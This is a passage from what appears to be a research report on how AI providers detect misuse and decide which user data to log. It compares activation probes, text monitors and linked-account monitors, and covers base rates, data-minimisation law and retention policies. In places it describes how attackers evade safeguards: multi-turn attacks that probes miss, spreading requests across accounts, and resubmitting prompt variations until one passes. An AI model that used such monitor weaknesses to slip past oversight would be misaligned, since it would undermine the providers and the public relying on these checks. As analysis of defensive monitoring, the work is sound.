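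Kramár and colleagues also compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompts as text. On a weighted average of several kinds of error, the probe scored 2.64 percent and Flash 2.04 percent, where lower is better. They made different mistakes:

| Share missed | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
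| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

A system that ran Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

### A probe against a text monitor

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, a language model developer, compared two monitors in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. One was a probe trained on about a million labelled conversation segments, each a single request, action or explanation. The other was Kimi K3, a language model that read each segment and the text before it. The researchers set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a validation set, then repeated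 the test with a limit of 1 percent.

| Result on the test set | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught, 5% limit | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged, 5% limit | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 5% limit | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% limit | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% limit | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 1% limit | 1.0% | 1.2% |

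The 20-point gap on harmful segments doesn't measure what activations add to text, because no monitor in the comparison used both. The monitors also learned the task differently, the probe from a million examples and Kimi K3 from written instructions alone. The probe flagged more of the harmless segments too, so part of the gap may reflect a general tendency to flag more.

Whole conversations matter more to a provider deciding which accounts to investigate. For these, the gap is only 1.5 points at the 5 percent limit but 15 points at the 1 percent limit. Signals that seem interchangeable at a loose limit may therefore not be at a strict one, and a provider needs a strict limit when looking for something rare.

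The probe's advantage also depends on the text being tested. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 1,000 isolated harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity, and Kimi K3 and two other language models reading the text did better than the probe when false alarms had to stay below 10 percent.

A comparison among their probes is closer to a proper test. One version scored each word from its own activations, while another also kept a running memory of earlier activations. With the memory, the score for segments rose from 0.835 to 0.884, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score covers only false-alarm rates up to 10 percent. They tuned the two versions separately, so memory wasn't the only difference, but the result agrees with the Oxford finding that history helps.

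*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has the model itself write a short assessment of each conversation. The assessment records whether the conversation may be harmful and in what way, how urgently a person should review it, and whether the model refused, with a one-sentence explanation. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two methods applied to the same text, so they don't show how much misuse either one catches. But in real traffic, the assessments have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is evidence that they add information beyond those methods.

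### What linking accounts adds

Activations and self-assessments are new ways of using one conversation. Other accounts' conversations can contain information that the conversation itself does not. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much a defender gains from them when an attacker spreads an operation over many accounts. Their monitor works in four steps:

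1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or enough suspicious requests have collected in its group, the system retrieves the related ones.
4. The same language model examines them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

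The baseline for the linked monitor was the same language model scoring each conversation separately. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, linking conversations raised the share of operations detected from 55 to 65.8 percent, and both monitors raised false alarms on 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. At 10 to 1, the linked monitor detected 81.1 to 87.2 percent of operations, depending on its settings, while the baseline detected 75.0 percent at a similar false alarm rate.

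The linked monitor can also produce fewer false alarms. To detect 85 percent of operations in the larger stream, it had to flag 4.3 percent of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0 percent for the standard monitor.

Among the monitoring experiments, this one comes closest to adding a signal while keeping the learner fixed. However, the linked monitor sometimes has the language model check a request a second time, which might help even without information from the other accounts. A fairer control would add a second check to the standard monitor too. There were only 50 attack tasks, so a gain of 11 points amounts to about five tasks. The harmful and harmless conversations also came from different sources, and differences in style may have made the harmful ones easier to group.

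Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large. This is a serious limitation for a provider with one harmful conversation in 10,000, since about one in 100 was harmful even in their larger stream. But they linked accounts only through similar content, while a provider could also use shared payment methods and network addresses, which helped Anthropic trace the distillation campaigns. Brown and colleagues didn't measure how much those would add.

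### When one segment in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose that one segment in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 93.1 percent of harmful segments and flags 5 percent of the others. Among 10,000 segments, it makes 0.931 correct flags on average and about 500 false ones. The share of flags that are correct is

0.931 / (0.931 + 0.05 × 9,999) = 0.19 percent,

or about one in 540.

This calculation misstates the Reflection AI probe's performance because the 5 percent limit applied to whole conversations, not segments. The next table repeats the calculation with the rates Alfano and colleagues observed.

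| Unit of counting | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Correct flags if 1 unit in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, whole test set | 93.1% | 10.83% | 0.09% |
| Segments, using false alarms from wholly harmless conversations | 93.1% | 0.80% | 1.2% |
| Conversations, test set | 94.1% | 5.44% | 0.17% |
| Conversations, using false alarms from ordinary coding sessions | 94.1% | 0.56% | 1.7% |

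The two figures for segments differ so much because the test set is artificially balanced. About 45 percent of its conversations contain harm, and in those the probe flagged 21 percent of the segments labelled harmless. Some of these flags may be correct, since Alfano and colleagues read some of the segments and found that many appeared harmful. In real traffic, nearly all harmless segments would come from harmless conversations, so 1.2 percent is the more realistic estimate.

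Ordinary coding sessions give the most favourable figure because they resemble attacks less than the harmless conversations in the test set do. All these figures would be about a tenth as large if one unit in 100,000 were harmful. The AUC would not change, so a provider can't infer from a high AUC how many flags will be correct.

At the test set's rates for conversations, the probe raises about 580 false flags for every correct one. To make half of the remaining flags correct, a second signal would have to remove all but about one in 580 of the false flags without losing any real cases. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well it separates harmful from harmless conversations among those the probe has already flagged. A signal that separates them well in general is little help if it makes the same mistakes as the probe.

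Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier comes closer to a workable rate. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or five in 10,000. At most one flag in five could be correct if one query in 10,000 were harmful, and at most one in 50 if one query in 100,000 were.

### Labels that come from the transcript

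These experiments mostly define harm by what a transcript contains, not by what happened to anyone. A language model labelled Alfano and colleagues' segments according to a written policy, and language models also graded the replies in the Constitutional Classifiers++ tests. When a label depends only on the transcript, the transcript is a Markov blanket of the label. Once the transcript is known, payment irregularities, outside observation and background information about the user can't improve predictions of the label, however useful they might be for predicting a real intrusion. Such experiments can compare ways of reading a transcript, but they can't justify dropping signals from outside it.

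Constructed cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones. In the Oxford transcripts of divided requests, a single language model wrote all the agent's messages. At the 1 percent limit, the Reflection AI probe caught 92 percent of harmful conversations from the company's automated testing, but 73 percent of those from deployment data. The share of harmless conversations it flagged was also about six times as large in the deployment data.

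None of these studies directly tests conditional independence, but some of the data needed already exist. Alfano and colleagues have scores from both the probe and Kimi K3 for nearly all of their 116,589 test segments. They could predict the label from Kimi K3's score alone, then from both scores, and compare the log loss on held-out conversations. If adding the probe's score didn't reduce the loss, it would be redundant given Kimi K3's score for predicting that label.

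For serious misuse, a provider would have to replace the label with confirmed harm and add signals from outside the transcript. It could then check, for example, whether payment irregularity still predicts harm among accounts with similar transcript scores. With so few confirmed cases, however, it could reliably detect only a large effect.

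## Legal rules and the choice of what to log

A provider that knew the Markov boundary of serious misuse would still have to decide what to log. It has to choose in advance, for every account, because it can't go back and record last month's network addresses once an account comes under suspicion. Whether a signal belongs to the boundary also doesn't depend on how intrusive it is. A count of an account's requests reveals little about its owner, but the text of those requests may contain medical records or a company's unreleased code.

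Logs have uses besides prediction. Investigators need them to trace a stolen key, a suspended customer may need them for an appeal, and a court may need both sides of a conversation. A signal that does not improve predictions of misuse may still be the only record that can settle one of these matters.

### Choosing signals by cost

A provider that accepts a small loss of information can look for the least burdensome set of signals that keeps the loss within the limit ε from the earlier formula. Suppose that a set's burden is the sum of its signals' burdens. Each signal's burden combines monetary cost, loss of privacy and inconvenience to customers, and is lower if the signal would help with appeals or investigations.

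For an invented example, take 10,000 accounts whose owners say they do security work. Half of them use the model on live systems. Half, independently of that, have no permission to test the systems they name. Of the 2,500 accounts that work on live systems without permission, 40 percent contribute to serious misuse, and no other accounts do. The provider could log three signals, all free of errors:

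- a tool-call record, which shows whether the account works on live systems (cost 3);
- a permission record, which shows whether the customer has proved that they may test those systems (cost 4);
- a message-text verdict, for which a language model reads everything the user types and reports whether the account works on live systems without permission (cost 10).

| Signals logged | Total cost | Information lost, bits per account |
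|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.226 |
| Tool-call record | 3 | 0.118 |
| Permission record | 4 | 0.118 |
| Tool-call and permission records | 7 | 0 |
| Message-text verdict | 10 | 0 |

The message-text verdict alone is the smallest set that loses no information, but the two records together also lose none and cost less. If the loss can be at most 0.02 bits, the provider should log the two records. If it can be up to 0.12 bits, the provider could log only the tool-call record, but it would lose about half of the available information.

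IAMB would miss the cheaper set. It would add the message-text verdict first, because that signal removes the most uncertainty, and then stop because no other signal would reduce the uncertainty further. Ranking signals by information per unit of cost would find the two records here. This method fails when two signals are informative only as a pair, because it would never select either one. A provider with 20 candidate signals could instead test all of the roughly one million possible sets.

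The answer depends on the costs, which are partly a matter of judgement. If proving permission required an identity check that customers hated, and the provider raised the cost of that proof above 7, the message-text verdict would become the lowest-cost choice.

Collecting signals in stages can reduce the cost. If the provider asks for proof of permission only when the tool-call record shows live-system activity, half the customers never have to supply it, and the average cost per account falls from 7 to 5. Staging works for a document that a customer can produce later, but not for a connection address that is lost unless someone records it at the time.

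### The checking problem

In the example, the provider already knew how much information it would lose by leaving out each signal. In practice, it has to estimate this from accounts for which it has both the signal and the outcome, so it has to collect a signal before it can show that the signal isn't needed.

A small random sample of accounts can miss serious misuse entirely when such misuse is rare, although sampling seems like the obvious compromise. If a provider has ten million accounts and 100 of them contribute to serious misuse in a year, a 1 percent sample contains 100,000 accounts but, on average, only one of those 100. There is a 37 percent chance that it contains none.

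Even recording the signal for everybody may not show whether it is useful. If it fires for 10 of the 100 misusing accounts and for 10 percent of innocent ones, the true rate for misusing accounts could still be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval), so a signal that looks useless might not be. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points, the provider would need about 860 cases, or more than eight years of data.

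The remaining doubt hardly matters for a signal that common among innocent accounts. Even at 18 percent, the signal would less than double the probability of misuse, from about one in 100,000 to about one in 56,000. The doubt matters more for rare signals, because a hundred cases can't show that such a signal is worthless. Suppose a signal fires for one innocent account in a million and for none of the 100 misusing accounts. It could still fire for 3 percent of misusing accounts in the long run, and an account that set it off would then have a 23 percent probability of misuse.

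### Checking with fewer records

A provider can get more cases than a random sample provides in several ways, without keeping everyone's data for years. The table compares them for the same ten million accounts, assuming that the provider's detectors flag 60 of the 100 misusing accounts within 30 days and that investigators confirm 50 cases in that time.

| Method | Misuse cases with the signal on record | Other accounts with the signal on record |
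|---|---|---|
| 1 percent random sample | About 1 | 100,000 |
| Delete after 30 days unless flagged | 60 | Everyone for 30 days, then accounts flagged by mistake |
| Delete after 30 days, then sample by outcome | 50 | Everyone for 30 days, then 10,000 |
| Record everyone for six months, then delete | About 50 | Everyone until the trial ends |

Deleting records after 30 days unless a detector has flagged the account costs little and limits the intrusion. But it brings back the selection effect that distorts case files, and so hides the signals that would find the misuse current detectors miss. Suppose detectors flag 60 of 100 misuse cases, and the provider wants to know whether shared payment methods reveal misuse. Of the 60 flagged cases, 6 share a payment method with another account, the same 10 percent as among innocent accounts. Of the 40 missed cases, 30 do. The full data would show a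 rate of 36 percent, but the provider has deleted the records of the missed cases, so the signal looks useless.

Sampling by outcome can avoid part of this problem. The provider keeps the signal for everyone for 30 days, then retains it only for confirmed cases and for one in 1,000 of the other accounts. A victim's report can confirm a case that no detector flagged. Because the retained data contain far too large a share of misuse, the provider has to correct the odds:

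true odds = odds in the retained data × (share of innocent accounts kept / share of misuse cases kept).

If the signal fires for 25 of the 50 retained cases and 100 of the 10,000 retained innocent accounts, the odds in those data are 0.25. The corrected odds are 0.25 × 0.001/0.5 = 0.0005, or about one in 2,000. The correction assumes that cases confirmed within 30 days resemble those confirmed later, which is doubtful if careful attackers take longer to catch.

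A time-limited trial doesn't depend on early detection. The provider records the extra signal for everyone for six months, waits for outcomes, analyses the data and then deletes it. But the trial intrudes on every user, and with 50 cases of misuse it has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a signal that fires for 20 percent of misusing accounts and 10 percent of innocent ones. The result also goes out of date, since attackers can change their habits after the trial ends.

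### Summaries instead of transcripts

Anthropic's Clio system studies how people use Claude without having analysts read conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's summaries, describes how the system works. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and is told to leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. It removes groups with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another language model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names.

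*Clio* (2024) warns that identifying details might survive several of these safeguards if their failures are correlated. The paper also notes that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any one person. Anthropic audits the system regularly for such problems.

Serious misuse is rare, so a summary's rule for protecting small groups of users can also remove the cases needed for choosing signals. If the minimum were 50, an intruder who held 20 unusual conversations would not appear in any summary. A summary of what people ask for also doesn't link each account's signals to its outcome, and every test for a Markov boundary requires that link.

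A provider could keep tables of counts instead of transcripts. Testing whether irregular payment (P) adds anything to live-system activity (O) takes only eight counts, one for each combination of P, O and the outcome. But the provider has to decide in advance which combinations to count. Small counts can also identify people. With three yes-or-no signals, 100 misuse cases average 12 or 13 per combination, so a minimum count of 50 would probably remove most of the combinations that matter.

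### Data minimisation law

Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is processed. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, notes that California's privacy law contains the same principle and that violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

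*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) examines six data protection laws from around the world and identifies two common requirements. An organisation must define a purpose before it collects data, and it may collect only data that serve this purpose. The paper translates these requirements into the optimisation problem of using as little data as possible while keeping the model's performance.

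This is close to the definition of a Markov boundary, but which signals are necessary depends on the purpose. A signal outside the boundary is hard to defend as necessary for predicting serious misuse, but it may be necessary if the purpose also includes investigating misuse and hearing appeals. A purpose as vague as "safety" could justify logging almost anything, so a provider that wants to use a boundary as evidence of necessity has to define the outcome first.

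Interchangeable signals also complicate the idea of necessity. In the example with three signals, the provider needs some of them, but no single one is necessary because the provider can log the others instead. A sensible reading of the principle would favour the least intrusive set that is adequate, much as choosing signals by cost does. A provider can also fail the adequacy requirement by collecting too little. Payment data alone, for example, would not be enough to judge whether somebody had broken into a hospital.

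No court or regulator has to accept a statistical definition of necessity. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on video surveillance, observes that legal texts leave room for interpretation and that machine-learning systems usually have no direct way to measure whether data are necessary. A Markov boundary could provide a measurement, but lawyers would still have to decide whether it matches what the law means by necessity.

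### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks (Article 12). Providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Article 19). Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty (Article 26). Providers must also monitor the systems after putting them on the market (Article 72).

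The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for certain uses, which National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chat assistant is usually outside the category, and a system doesn't fall into it merely because somebody could use it for a crime. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but it doesn't prescribe which signals to log.

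The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also gave the European Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The regulation also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the monitoring duty has little practical effect until they apply.

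Other parts of the amended Act already affect some providers:

- Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects observed or reported misuse. The regulation's preamble gives abuse detection as one possible safeguard.
- The Commission's AI Office can order a company to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers most systems for which one company built both the model and the product, such as its own chat assistant.

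Neither rule gives providers general permission to record users. Data protection law continues to apply under the same EU regulation. The ban on intimate images also concerns a different outcome from an intrusion or a weapons effort, so the signals that help a provider comply with it may not help predict Y.

Article 4a of the regulation provides a model for time-limited trials. It lets companies use sensitive personal data, exceptionally, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, record why the use was strictly necessary, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 4a doesn't authorise trials of misuse signals, but a provider that ran such a trial under the same conditions could defend it more easily than a provider that collected the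 data indefinitely in case they proved useful.

### Experiments on minimisation

A provider can log a signal in less detail instead of keeping or dropping it whole, for example by replacing an exact value with a range. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) introduced a method that removes some signals and makes others less detailed. For several types of model, it found data that could be removed or coarsened without reducing accuracy. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, by contrast, treats each piece of data as either collected or not.

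Coarsening would suit many usage signals. Suppose that 4 percent of accounts less than a week old misuse a model in some way, compared with 1 percent of all older accounts, and that age makes no other difference. The provider can then replace the exact opening date with a record of whether the account is less than a week old, without losing any information about misuse. But the cut-off matters. If 10 percent of accounts are less than a week old and another 20 percent are between a week and a month old, a cut-off of one month would assign all of these accounts a 2 percent probability of misuse. That is half the true figure for the newest accounts and twice the true figure for the others.

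"Without reducing accuracy" is also a dangerous standard for rare outcomes. If one account in 100,000 contributes to serious misuse, a provider that deleted every signal and classified every account as harmless would be right 99.999 percent of the time. A minimisation method that tried to preserve accuracy could therefore remove every signal. For serious misuse, the provider would have to preserve a different measure, such as the share of cases caught at a fixed number of false alarms.

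*Only Whats Necessary* measures data exposure and usefulness separately and looks for Pareto-optimal settings, where no alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. In the example with three signals, the Pareto-optimal choices are to log nothing, only the tool-call record, or both the tool-call and permission records. The permission record alone exposes more data than the tool-call record and loses just as much information. The message-text verdict exposes more data than the two records together and does not reduce the information loss. No value of ε, the loss the provider accepts, could therefore justify logging the verdict, so the provider can reject it before choosing ε.

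*Only Whats Necessary* also criticises earlier studies for measuring quantities such as information loss without directly measuring how much private information leaks. Counting signals has the same problem, because the number of signals logged does not show how much they reveal. To find out how much a set of signals exposes, a provider has to test what an outsider could infer from it.

### How long providers keep conversations

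The large providers' published terms mostly limit how long whole conversations are kept and do not specify which signals to keep. For business customers who use models through an API, the standard periods are similar. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days, with exceptions. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Google's *Additional usage policies* sets a 55-day period for the Gemini API, while Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's and other companies' models, has several sets of rules.

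| Service | Prompts and responses | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | At least 30 days | Customer-held logs, or temporary zero retention, for eligible customers |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention with approval |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | – |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts only, after a flag, for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
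| Google Cloud, designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for some models, with the model provider's approval |

Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. Consumer accounts follow different rules. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, chats stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and Anthropic then removes them from its storage within 30 days.

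A provider can still keep some signals under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers and, according to its *API and data retention*, may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI likewise keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report.

If classifier results screened off the full text from misuse, keeping only those results would lose no information about misuse. Anthropic concluded that they do not for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since June 9, 2026, even customers with zero-retention agreements have had to accept 30 days of retention to use these models. It gives the example of an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each request might receive an unremarkable score, so the pattern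 appears only when somebody compares the texts.

That example doesn't necessarily require storing the text. For one of its own models, Google Cloud may turn prompts into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words. A ten-word prompt has seven runs of four words, and changing its last word alters only one of them, so a computer can recognise near-copies by counting the runs they share. A count of near-copies might capture most of what the full text reveals about this kind of attack, but it would reveal much less about an operation that uses a different prompt at every step.

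Thirty days is also short compared with some of the cases described earlier. The activist who used stolen keys worked for a month, and the Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed his plans for two. If no classifier flagged such a conversation, a provider with a 30-day log would only ever have part of it.

### Logs that the customer holds

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic's rule. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can choose to share the content for an appeal or an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews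 Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans are not included.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system that would store logs in the customer's own cloud storage, automatically review a rolling window of traffic, and send alerts to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with zero retention.

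Both systems change who holds the data more than how much data exists. The conversations stay in a log for some time, so a thief or a court could still obtain them. But the AI company's employees cannot read them at will, and a bank can apply its own rules on who may see a client's file.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense for stolen keys, because the customer can cancel the key. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, or if the attacker is the employee who reads the alerts. The provider then has to act on the output of its automated systems, while the attacker controls the rest of the evidence. OpenAI can get around this because it has reserved the right, with written notice, to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a specific customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read the conversations that its classifiers flag.

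Separate storage also makes it harder to find signals that depend on comparing customers. To catch someone who spreads requests over several organisations' keys, as the activist did, automated review would have to compare logs across customers, or at least send the provider a derived signal such as the network address. The provider would also have to search for a Markov boundary where the logs are stored and combine the results, because it could no longer analyse all its accounts in one place.

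### Whether to log less or more

The case for logging less starts with how rare misuse is. With 100 misusing accounts among ten million, a provider that stores everyone's conversations holds about 100,000 innocent people's data for every account it is looking for. If it could show that a few coarse signals contain nearly all the information about misuse, prediction would not be a good reason to keep the rest. A smaller log also limits what thieves can steal and what governments can demand. Javadi and colleagues add that monitoring can deter customers with commercially sensitive work and may increase the provider's legal liability, presumably because a company that monitors its customers will find it harder to claim it didn't know about misuse.

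The opposing argument is that such a proof is unlikely for serious misuse. A hundred cases can't rule out a rare but decisive signal, and a boundary found in last year's data doesn't cover an attack invented next year. When that attack appears, a provider can look back for earlier victims and for the signals that would have revealed it only if it already has detailed logs.

Without a limit, this second argument would justify logging everything, because any signal might turn out to matter one day. It is much stronger for keeping data for weeks than for years, and for signals with a plausible connection to known attacks than for everything a provider could record. Suppose storing 30 days of everyone's conversations let a provider stop 10 more of the 100 cases each year. It would be storing the conversations of a million accounts for each extra case it stopped. Many people would accept that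 to prevent attacks on hospitals, but far fewer would accept it to prevent routine fraud.

The number of extra cases found through stored conversations therefore matters most, and Anthropic did not give one when it announced either its 30-day rule or the system of customer-held logs. It could estimate the number without recording any new data about anyone, by checking whether investigators would have found each confirmed case from classifier scores and account metadata alone. The estimate would leave out cases that both methods missed, but it would show whether stored conversations helped find enough of the known cases to justify keeping them.
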